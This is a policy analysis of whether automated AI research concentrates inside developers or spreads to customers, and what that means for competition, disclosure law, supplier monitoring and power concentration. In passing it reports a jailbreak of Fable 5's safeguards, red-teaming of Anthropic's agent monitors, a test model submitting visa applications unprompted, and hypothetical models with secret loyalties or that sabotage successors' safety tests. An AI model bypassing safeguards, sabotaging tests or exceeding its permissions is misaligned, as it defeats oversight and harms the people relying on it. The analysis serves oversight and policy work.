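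Separation would remove the incentive by forbidding one company to own both the model and the applications. Its effect on price depends on how much the applications compete. In the chemistry example with a single software firm, separation would raise the price from 60 to 80 and halve the number of users. With many competing programs, it would not bring back a second profit margin. A separated developer would also lose what it learns from using its own model, and that learning was one of Anthropic's reasons for starting drug programmes. Besanson treats separation as a last resort.

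Compulsory licensing could require a developer to share patents, technical information or the model itself. This would help outsiders most in markets where the dominant firm does not control their customers, as was the case with Bell Labs. A regulator would have to identify any secret training methods before ordering their disclosure.

Forced disclosure can also raise prices. In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer may charge a low fee at first because it expects to keep the customer. If it has to publish everything that makes a rival's model easier to adapt, it no longer expects to keep the customer and raises the fee immediately, from 0.5 to 2.5 in the paper's example. The harm outweighs the benefit only for about the top 4% of the range of learning strengths considered, so this is a reason to watch prices after a disclosure rule, not to reject the rule.

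Protecting competing applications does not always help their users. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two competing firms that pay a developer to adapt its AI model with their data. In this model, stronger price competition lowers prices but gives the firms less reason to invest in quality, and it helps consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. Making quality easier to compare, also in the model, always benefits consumers, but it reduces the two firms' profits and raises the developer's.

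Merger review can stop a problem before customers become dependent. In a case like SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, an authority could ask how much the merged company would save in fees, whether competing models would remain available on equal terms, and how easily users could move their work elsewhere. It could then make equal access and easy switching conditions of approval. But delaying or blocking a sale hurts small research firms that depend on being bought.

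Merger review also misses businesses that a developer builds itself. Anthropic began competing with its coding customers by launching Claude Code, which gave authorities no merger to examine. It could expand its drug research in the same way, by hiring chemists and giving them more computing power.

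## What regulators and outsiders can see and control under each outcome

Safety regulators, like merger reviewers, can miss research that a developer starts internally, because a company does not have to tell anyone when its models begin a new project. To oversee dangerous research, regulators have to know that it is happening, judge how dangerous it is, intervene if necessary, and establish who is responsible for any harm. Concentrating research in a few developers makes it easier to intervene and establish responsibility, but harder to detect the research and judge its danger, because outsiders see little of what these companies do internally.

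### What outsiders can see inside a developer

If automated research and development is pulled inside frontier AI companies, an inspector would have only a handful of companies to visit, and each could look up which models ran, on how many chips and with whose approval. The inspector would find it harder to know when to visit and what to ask for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that once a model is on sale, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, whether or not its developer cooperates. Regulators don't have these sources for a model that only its developer uses.

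Internal models can also be more dangerous than public ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that some employees work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters that customers get. Employees also get new models early, and Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it.

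Downstream research usually becomes visible eventually. For example, a developer with a new drug needs a regulator's permission to test it in people. AI R&D may never need such permission, so whether outsiders can see it depends much more on disclosure rules.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is one of the few laws that explicitly mention internal use. Kwon and Casper, as well as Delaney and colleagues, describe its main requirements for large frontier developers and the gaps in them.

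| Requirement | Gap |
|---|---|
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | The law sets no minimum standard for the precautions |
| Review safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company | The law does not define "extensively" |
| Send the state confidential summaries of internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state gets no test data and has no independent way to check the summaries |
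| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Regulators learn about failures but not about normal operations |
| Protect employees who report dangers | The protection covers only staff whose job involves such risks |

Developers also have to publish a report on each new model, but only when they make it available to someone else. New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical, except that it requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, has no equivalent protection for employees, and makes large developers register with the state. Registration identifies the companies but not the models they use internally.

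Periodic summaries also work poorly for internal models because the models can change so often. Suppose a developer assesses a model and then improves it by 0.5% every working day. After 60 working days, the model is about 35% better, although no single change looked important enough to report. METR estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026, so a regulator that gets a summary every three months could first read about a model after its public release.

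### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that only its developer uses. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that it usually could, but calls the question open. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. The Act would therefore seem to cover a developer whose staff in Paris use an internal coding agent.

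General-purpose models such as Claude are a harder case because the Act applies to them only once a company places them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that does research will nearly always be part of such a system because it needs tools to run code and experiments.

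The same recital exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could plausibly claim this exemption for a model that sorts its office records, but much less plausibly for one that helps train its next commercial model.

Another exemption covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly. A small model built only to study how neural networks work might qualify, but a system for making better use of chips in training would not, because that is product research. He admits the boundary is blurred, since a scientific finding can end up in the next product. On his reading, a developer's internal drug programme would probably not qualify if it used a general-purpose model, because that model was not developed specifically for science.

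Where automated research and development happens affects how much regulators learn about it. Developers of general-purpose models can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks when the developer places it on the market. For purely internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to get only a high-level description of safety procedures. But if Pistillo is right that internal use counts as placing a model on the market under Recital 97 of the Act, developers would seem to have to submit the detailed report for those models too.

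### Proposals for better disclosure

Charnock and colleagues list what developers should disclose about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, such as how long agents work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These disclosures would help a regulator distinguish a company with good coding assistants from one whose agents largely build the next model. Developers would also report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

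Delaney and colleagues would require a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would assess the means, motive and opportunity for harm, both by the model itself and by employees who misuse it. They would keep the part about employees confidential, since describing the safeguards could help someone get around them.

Disclosure can also intensify competition. If a company announced that it had shifted many of its chips to automated research, its rivals might shift theirs too. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors.

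Regulators would also need a rule for which internal models to cover, and Kwon and Casper compare two options. A rule based on what a model does, such as working on sensitive infrastructure, would match the danger more closely but rely on companies' own descriptions. A rule based on how much computing power a model uses would be easier to check, but it could include harmless models and miss dangerous ones that use little.

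Someone still has to check what companies report. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Outsiders can evidently find problems that staff have missed, but Rein needed Anthropic's cooperation. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. Officials would still have to know which company to ask, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model used only inside the company that developed it.

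### Voluntary commitments in the United States

For now, the US government relies mainly on promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump has called it "morally binding". Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

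The companies set dates for their pledges at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

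The controls should monitor models in "critical areas" and stop them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *White House Super Intelligence Task Force Meets Six Companies* (2026) that the critical areas were still not fully defined. An audit that covered only system access could confirm that an agent had kept to its permissions, but not whether its research was dangerous.

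The administration's AI task force is also building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar incidents. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, in October. Earlier that week, it had told companies to report and fix misbehaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force did this after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. That incident involved a government office, but a model that spoiled its developer's own experiments might leave no trace outside the company.

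### Suppliers as inspectors of their customers

Regulators cannot inspect every laboratory that uses a model through an API, but they could require the few suppliers to check their customers. Banks already have similar duties to identify their account holders and report suspicious payments. An AI supplier can verify a customer's identity and institution, scan requests and answers for signs of dangerous work, and refuse to help with it. It can reserve sensitive abilities for approved institutions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in biology, and withdraw access immediately if it finds a problem.

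Scanning accounts for dangerous use works badly when dangerous customers are very rare. Suppose ten of a supplier's million research accounts are dangerous, and its scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine dangerous accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. If the supplier limits the sensitive abilities to 20,000 approved accounts, two of them dangerous, the scanner will flag about 20 harmless accounts and, on average, 1.8 dangerous ones. About one flag in 12 is then correct, and a small team could investigate every flagged account. Tiered access keeps some people out and also makes monitoring more practical.

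A supplier cannot see a customer's laboratory, unpublished data or questions to other suppliers. It also has trouble judging the customer's intentions, because work on a vaccine can look much like work on a weapon. The supplier can stop helping by withdrawing access, but the customer keeps the earlier answers and may move to another supplier unless the suppliers share warnings.

Because a supplier may compete with the customers it monitors, regulators could forbid its safety reviewers from sharing what they read with its product and research teams, though compliance would be hard to check. A supplier might also use safety as an excuse to cut off a rival, so customers would need an independent body to hear appeals.

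These tools do not work on open-weight models, which users can also retrain to stop them refusing requests. Outside researchers can examine an open model without permission, which helps them judge its dangers. But authorities have to intervene through others, such as cloud companies or laboratory suppliers. The best open models are only months behind closed ones, so monitoring API customers mainly gains time to prepare other defences.

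### More users, more people who notice faults

Outside users also help with oversight by finding faults. Suppose each person who uses a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing and reporting a particular fault in a given month. If only 1,000 employees use the model, there is about a 10% chance that anyone reports the fault that month, whereas a report is almost certain with 100,000 customers.

The calculation assumes that people notice the fault independently and that someone reads their reports. Employees may also be much better than customers at recognising a serious problem. By the time customers discover a fault, it may already have affected many of them.

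Customers also see only how the model behaves on their own tasks. If a model secretly weakened the safety tests of its successor, customers would be unlikely to notice because they never give it that kind of work. Employees might be the only people who could report it, so protecting them matters more for AI R&D than for most research.

### One hazardous biology project

Suppose a team wants to study how a virus might change so that existing vaccines no longer work. The results could help vaccine makers prepare but could also help someone cause an outbreak. A model would plan the research and interpret the results, and a laboratory would run the experiments.

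| Step | Inside a developer | Through an API | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Colleagues and internal logs could reveal the project; regulators might depend on a later summary or an employee | The supplier's identity checks or scans could reveal it | Probably nobody outside the team knows until it needs materials or approval |
| Judging the danger | The company can examine the whole project but has an interest in it | The supplier sees the requests but not the laboratory | Laboratory suppliers and safety committees see only their own part |
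| Intervening | Managers can stop it immediately; a regulator has to find out first | The supplier can refuse or withdraw access | Only the laboratory, its funders and suppliers, or the authorities can stop it |
| Assigning responsibility | Mainly the company | The team, and perhaps a supplier that ignored warnings | The team, if anyone can trace it |

Inside a developer, a safety review could stop a project before the model answers any questions. The review is less reliable if managers badly want the results, and one employee working secretly might avoid it. Delaney and colleagues list developing biological weapons among the possible misuses by insiders, who may have access to a model without safety filters. The company could later use its logs to work out who approved what, but an investigator would depend on the company to hand over those logs.

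An API supplier could also stop the project at the start by refusing an unverified team access to sensitive biology. If the team belonged to an approved institution, the supplier would have to rely on scanning, and might reasonably conclude that the project was vaccine research. The institution's safety committee would be better able to judge, because it could ask about the experiments.

The laboratory stage gives outsiders another chance to see or control research in all three cases. Many, but not all, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they request. These checks don't depend on who owns the model, so they would help whether research moves into AI companies or spreads among users. But a developer that ran its own laboratory and made its own DNA would no longer need those companies.

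### Whether developers should merge with one another

A DNA company can refuse a developer's order partly because the developer does not own the company. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a post by the AI research group AI Impacts, applies similar reasoning to slowing the development of dangerous AI. It argues that this would be easiest if competing AI companies merged with each other but not with companies at other stages of production. A single developer would have no rival to race against, and if separate companies made the chips, operating systems, training data, base models and final adjustments, any of the five could make it harder for the others to continue.

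Suppose each company has a 30% chance of refusing, out of caution, to take part in a dangerous project. A company's refusal stops the project only if no other company can take its place.

| Structure of the industry | Chance that refusals stop the project |
|---|---|
| One company at each of five stages | 83% |
| One company that owns all five stages | 30% |
| Three rivals at each of five stages | 13% |
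| Three rivals that each own all five stages | 3% |

The 83% figure assumes that the five companies decide independently (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). In practice, they would see much of the same evidence and face similar commercial pressure. If all five always made the same decision, the chance would be 30%, the same as for a single company.

A refusal may also be less effective than in the example. AI Impacts itself doubts that any one company could stop development completely, and a developer could continue for some time on chips it already has. Companies could also refuse for bad reasons. Because each would be the only company at its stage, it could hold up a harmless project to get better terms.

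The five stages do not include firms that use finished models for research, so applying the argument to those firms extends it. The argument works moderately well for drug research, because a developer without a laboratory needs another firm's help, though it can choose among many and needs only one that is willing. The argument hardly works for AI R&D, which a developer can do without its customers' help. Customers could stop paying for the next chips, but this would make a difference only if a large share of customers did it.

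Merging the developers would also remove some sources of information. Regulators could no longer compare one company's safety tests with another's, and no competitor would have a reason to expose the merged company's faults. A merger within one country might not end the race, because foreign developers would remain.

In a reply to *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, one reader argues that AI is easiest to control through the companies that the rest of the supply chain depends on. The reader adds that those companies are also likely to collect most of the profit, so they will have the most resources to resist regulation. A merged developer would be in that position and could spend more on lawyers and lobbying than any of the separate companies could before the merger.

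## How many actors can direct powerful systems

If the leading AI developers merged, one company's managers would decide what the strongest models work on. Millions of people might still have accounts without directing the models. Directing a system means setting its goals and being able to keep using it. A laboratory that chooses which disease its rented model studies sets the goals, but it does not fully direct the model if someone else can cut off access halfway through the project.

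### The effective number of directors

A plain count of directors would treat a company with a third of the world's research computing and a student with a laptop as equals. The effective number of directors gives more weight to larger shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each *s* is one actor's share of the computing power used for research. Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. Ten actors with equal shares give an *N* of 10, but if one of them has 90% and the other nine split the rest, *N* is about 1.2.

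Suppose five developers direct 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of research computing. The squares of these shares add up to 0.225, so *N*, the reciprocal of that sum, is 4.4. If 1,000 customers direct half of the computing, split equally among them, the developers' shares halve and their part of the sum falls to 0.05625. The customers add only 0.00025, so *N* rises to 17.7.

| Who directs the research computing | Effective number of directors |
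|---|---|
| The five developers | 4.4 |
| The five developers, after the two largest merge | 2.7 |
| Developers half, 1,000 equal customers half | 17.7 |
| Developers half, a million equal customers half | 17.8 |
| Developers 20%, 1,000 equal customers 80% | 104 |

Adding 999,000 customers barely changes the result, because what matters is how much the developers keep for themselves.

The higher figures assume that customers can keep using the models. If developers can cut them off at will, the number of actors with ultimate control is again 4.4, whoever chooses the daily tasks. Most customers are between these two cases. A customer that can switch suppliers within a week loses little if one developer cuts it off, but would have no supplier to switch to if all the developers did so together.

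Some actors also get more research out of each chip than others. If developers get twice as much from each chip with their unreleased models as customers get with the models available to them, developers direct two thirds of the research in the third row, and *N* falls from 17.7 to about 10. Users of open-weight models have secure access, but they also get less research out of each chip because their models lag behind.

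### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners to use in defending software. Three days later the US government sent the company an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

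Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

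Mythos 5 became available again only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

A laboratory that had built an experiment around Fable 5 lost the model for almost three weeks, though neither the laboratory nor Anthropic had chosen to stop. It could fall back on older Claude models or on another developer's. The American government had a veto over the models but did not direct their work, and it could not have recalled Kimi K2.7. If all five developers in the example were American, the effective number of directors would still be 4.4, but all five would need one government's permission.

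The order may also have concentrated access more than anyone intended. As Anthropic described it, the order did not stop the company's American employees from using the models internally, so a rule against foreign users could have left the developer as the only user.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both companies wanted the government to follow a fixed procedure instead of ruling case by case. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law to set out how. The administration had described its vetting of new models as voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the vetting is licensing in practice. It adds that the administration reportedly finalised the framework in August without publishing it. Even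 a strict rule, if published, would be easier for a laboratory to plan around than an unpublished one, because the laboratory could tell in advance what might end its access.

### The argument against concentration

The effective number of directors counts a company as one actor, whether its chief executive needs the help of ten people or ten thousand. The argument that concentration is dangerous begins with how many people are needed. Automation lets a developer work with fewer people, and those it doesn't need can't stop a project by refusing to take part. The few who remain in charge could then use the company for their own purposes. Because the company has some of the world's most capable AI, doing so could give them unusual influence over everyone else.

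The premise about staff is plausible but has not yet come true. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected people to become the bottleneck in AI research and companies to try to remove them. People still set the research priorities and supervise the work. Automation can also make each researcher more productive, which gives companies a reason to hire more of them. That effect may not last long in AI research, where each extra person adds less than the one before. The argument would also hold if a company dismissed no one but stopped relying on its staff for the work that matters.

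Refusal is a stronger check on plans that need more people. Suppose a chief executive wants to train a model that secretly favours the company's interests when it advises governments. If 50 people have to cooperate and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is 92%. If automation reduces the 50 to three, the chance falls to 14%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently. Colleagues who believe in their company's mission may all go along with a bad plan, so a large team may be less of a safeguard than the 92% suggests.

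Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) extend the argument to the seizure of a state in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, people who seized power depended on soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others later use, perhaps in an army. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, hacking and weapons design.

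Keeping research in-house makes sole access more likely, since outsiders would not have the model or know much about what it can do. Its effect on secret loyalties is less clear. A model with a hidden loyalty can do more harm if a thousand ministries and companies use it than if it is used only inside the company that built it. Counting those customers would raise the effective number of directors, even though they would not really be setting the model's goals. But they could test the model, compare it with other suppliers' models and publish anything suspicious.

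A company's present leaders may not stay in charge, so trusting them is not enough. Once models do the research, a hostile investor or a government could take over the company without worrying that its researchers might resign. Three people are also easier to bribe or threaten than three hundred.

Critics of this argument can point out that a developer is far from being a state. It depends on chip makers, power companies, courts and paying customers, and in June a single government letter made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models the same day. That is good evidence that a company cannot easily defy a government. But this dependence does not protect against people in government who want more power, and a government that can decide who uses the best models has more to gain from misusing that authority as the models improve.

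Automation could also increase scrutiny. A company that can afford a thousand automated researchers can afford automated reviewers to read every change to its training code, which no human team has time to do. Models could also refuse to help with an illegal plan, or report it, but whether they do depends on who instructs and trains them. Automated reviewers might add to the 14% if they report to a board or an outside auditor, but not if they answer only to the chief executive.

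The advantage a small group could gain depends on how fast AI research speeds up. If progress is gradual and rivals are only a few months behind, no group has exclusive abilities for long. The concerns Field and colleagues' interviewees raised most often were power concentration and fast progress out of public view, but the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were.

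### The argument against wide access

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom expects that if anyone could have built a bomb at home, many cities would have been destroyed, whatever governments did. Banning the research would not have kept the method secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have discovered it too.

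Nick Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems when national security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

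For AI, the argument depends on how many people can use a dangerous ability. If one person in a million would use it to cause a catastrophe, there is about a 0.1% chance that a group of 1,000 includes such a person. A group of ten million would include ten on average. These people would also need a model capable enough to help them and any materials their plan required. The danger therefore varies a great deal between fields, because someone can launch a cyberattack with little more than a computer but would need a laboratory to make a biological weapon.

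Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. One of his more modest proposals is that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that not everybody can buy a machine that makes it. An AI company follows the same pattern when it sells access to a model through an API and checks its customers. Publishing the model's weights is like selling the machine, because others can then run the model without those checks.

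Events in autumn 2026 gave the argument some support. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining software for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The resulting agents cost little to run, and they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools, Artex.

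The attackers were not using new weaknesses, however. The agency said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools were noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now. These attacks differ from a bomb made of glass and a battery because victims could have defended themselves. The illegal resellers also weaken the contrast between open and closed models, since a developer can keep its weights secret and still lose track of who uses the model.

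The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and he worries that extreme cases make for bad policy. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or several other harms. The British findings could be the start of such a series for hacking, but they cover a few months and measure the number of attacks. Hanson is asking how much damage a small group can do, which could stay flat while attacks multiply.

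Defenders also benefit from wide access. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. But he also warned of a sharp increase in incidents, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Another NCSC official expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. A fix only protects organisations that install it, so attackers can still exploit the flaw in any organisation that has not.

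The strongest remedies for misuse could concentrate power dangerously. Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world in general would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance, and for some inventions constant worldwide surveillance. Whoever ran that surveillance would have enormous power. The surveillance might also radicalise some of the people it watched, and so create more attackers.

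### Arrangements in between

The danger of concentration depends on the largest shares of computing power, while that of misuse depends on how many people have enough access to do serious harm. In the earlier example, going from 1,000 customers to a million raised the effective number of directors by less than 1%, but would multiply the number of potential attackers by a thousand. A society could therefore avoid much of the danger of concentration by giving secure access to a few hundred or a few thousand organisations, without giving the most dangerous abilities to everyone.

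The simplest arrangement is to keep several developers competing. In mid-2026 Big Technology counted five to seven companies that might share the frontier, partly because Google, Meta and SpaceX could afford to invest without quick profits. Seven equal developers would give an *N* of 7. If one developer had 60% of research computing and four others had 10% each, *N* would be 2.5, although customers could still choose among five suppliers.

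Having several developers does not guarantee that any of them will sell its best model. Suppose preparing a model for sale costs each developer 20, and a sole seller would earn 150 from customers. If all of them sold, competition would push prices down to the cost of computing and each would lose its 20. Every developer might then keep its model in-house without any agreement to do so. This is unlikely to last, because preparing a basic service can be cheap and the first company to sell can win customers who stay. Competition also doesn't remove a veto that one government holds over all the companies.

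Guaranteed access for universities and public bodies would make more actors independent of the developers. OpenAI's free access for academic researchers does not do this, because the company can end the offer. A guarantee would have to prevent the developer from withdrawing access except for misuse, with an independent body to decide disputed cases. It would also have to specify how new the models must be, or a developer could meet its obligation with last year's models.

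Suppose the law reserved 20% of research computing for 100 such institutions in equal parts, and the five developers kept their relative shares of the rest. The effective number of directors with secure access would rise from 4.4 to 6.9. If a single public agency chose all the projects, the number would rise only to 5.4. A hundred institutions are also few enough to check properly. But a fifth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $2 billion, and somebody would have to pay for that computing or accept slower progress on the company's own models.

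Neither arrangement covers a model that its developer has not released. Under shared control, the developer would need others' agreement before using such a model for certain purposes, such as training its successor. After the June order, Anthropic promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for tests. Officials can learn a good deal that way, but the company still decides how it uses its models internally.

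The number of approvals required makes a large difference. Suppose three bodies (the developer's board, a government office and an independent panel) each have a 20% chance of approving a dangerous project and a 90% chance of approving a good one.

| Rule | Dangerous project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 90% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10% | 97% |
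| All three must agree | 0.8% | 73% |

Requiring approval from two of the three bodies stops more dangerous projects and blocks fewer good ones than relying on one body, because one body's mistake no longer decides the outcome. Requiring all three approvals stops nearly every dangerous project but also blocks over a quarter of the good ones. These gains disappear if the bodies make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all rely on the developer's account of the project. The government office would need its own testers, and the panel would need members whose careers don't depend on the company or the government.

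Shared control would also have to keep up with the research. A committee could not review every experiment when agents work several times as many hours as people do, but it could review a few larger decisions, such as starting a major training run, giving agents permission to change the training process, or removing a model's safety filters for a particular team. The developer could still divide an important project into pieces too small to need approval, so the bodies sharing control would need access to its computing logs as well as a vote.
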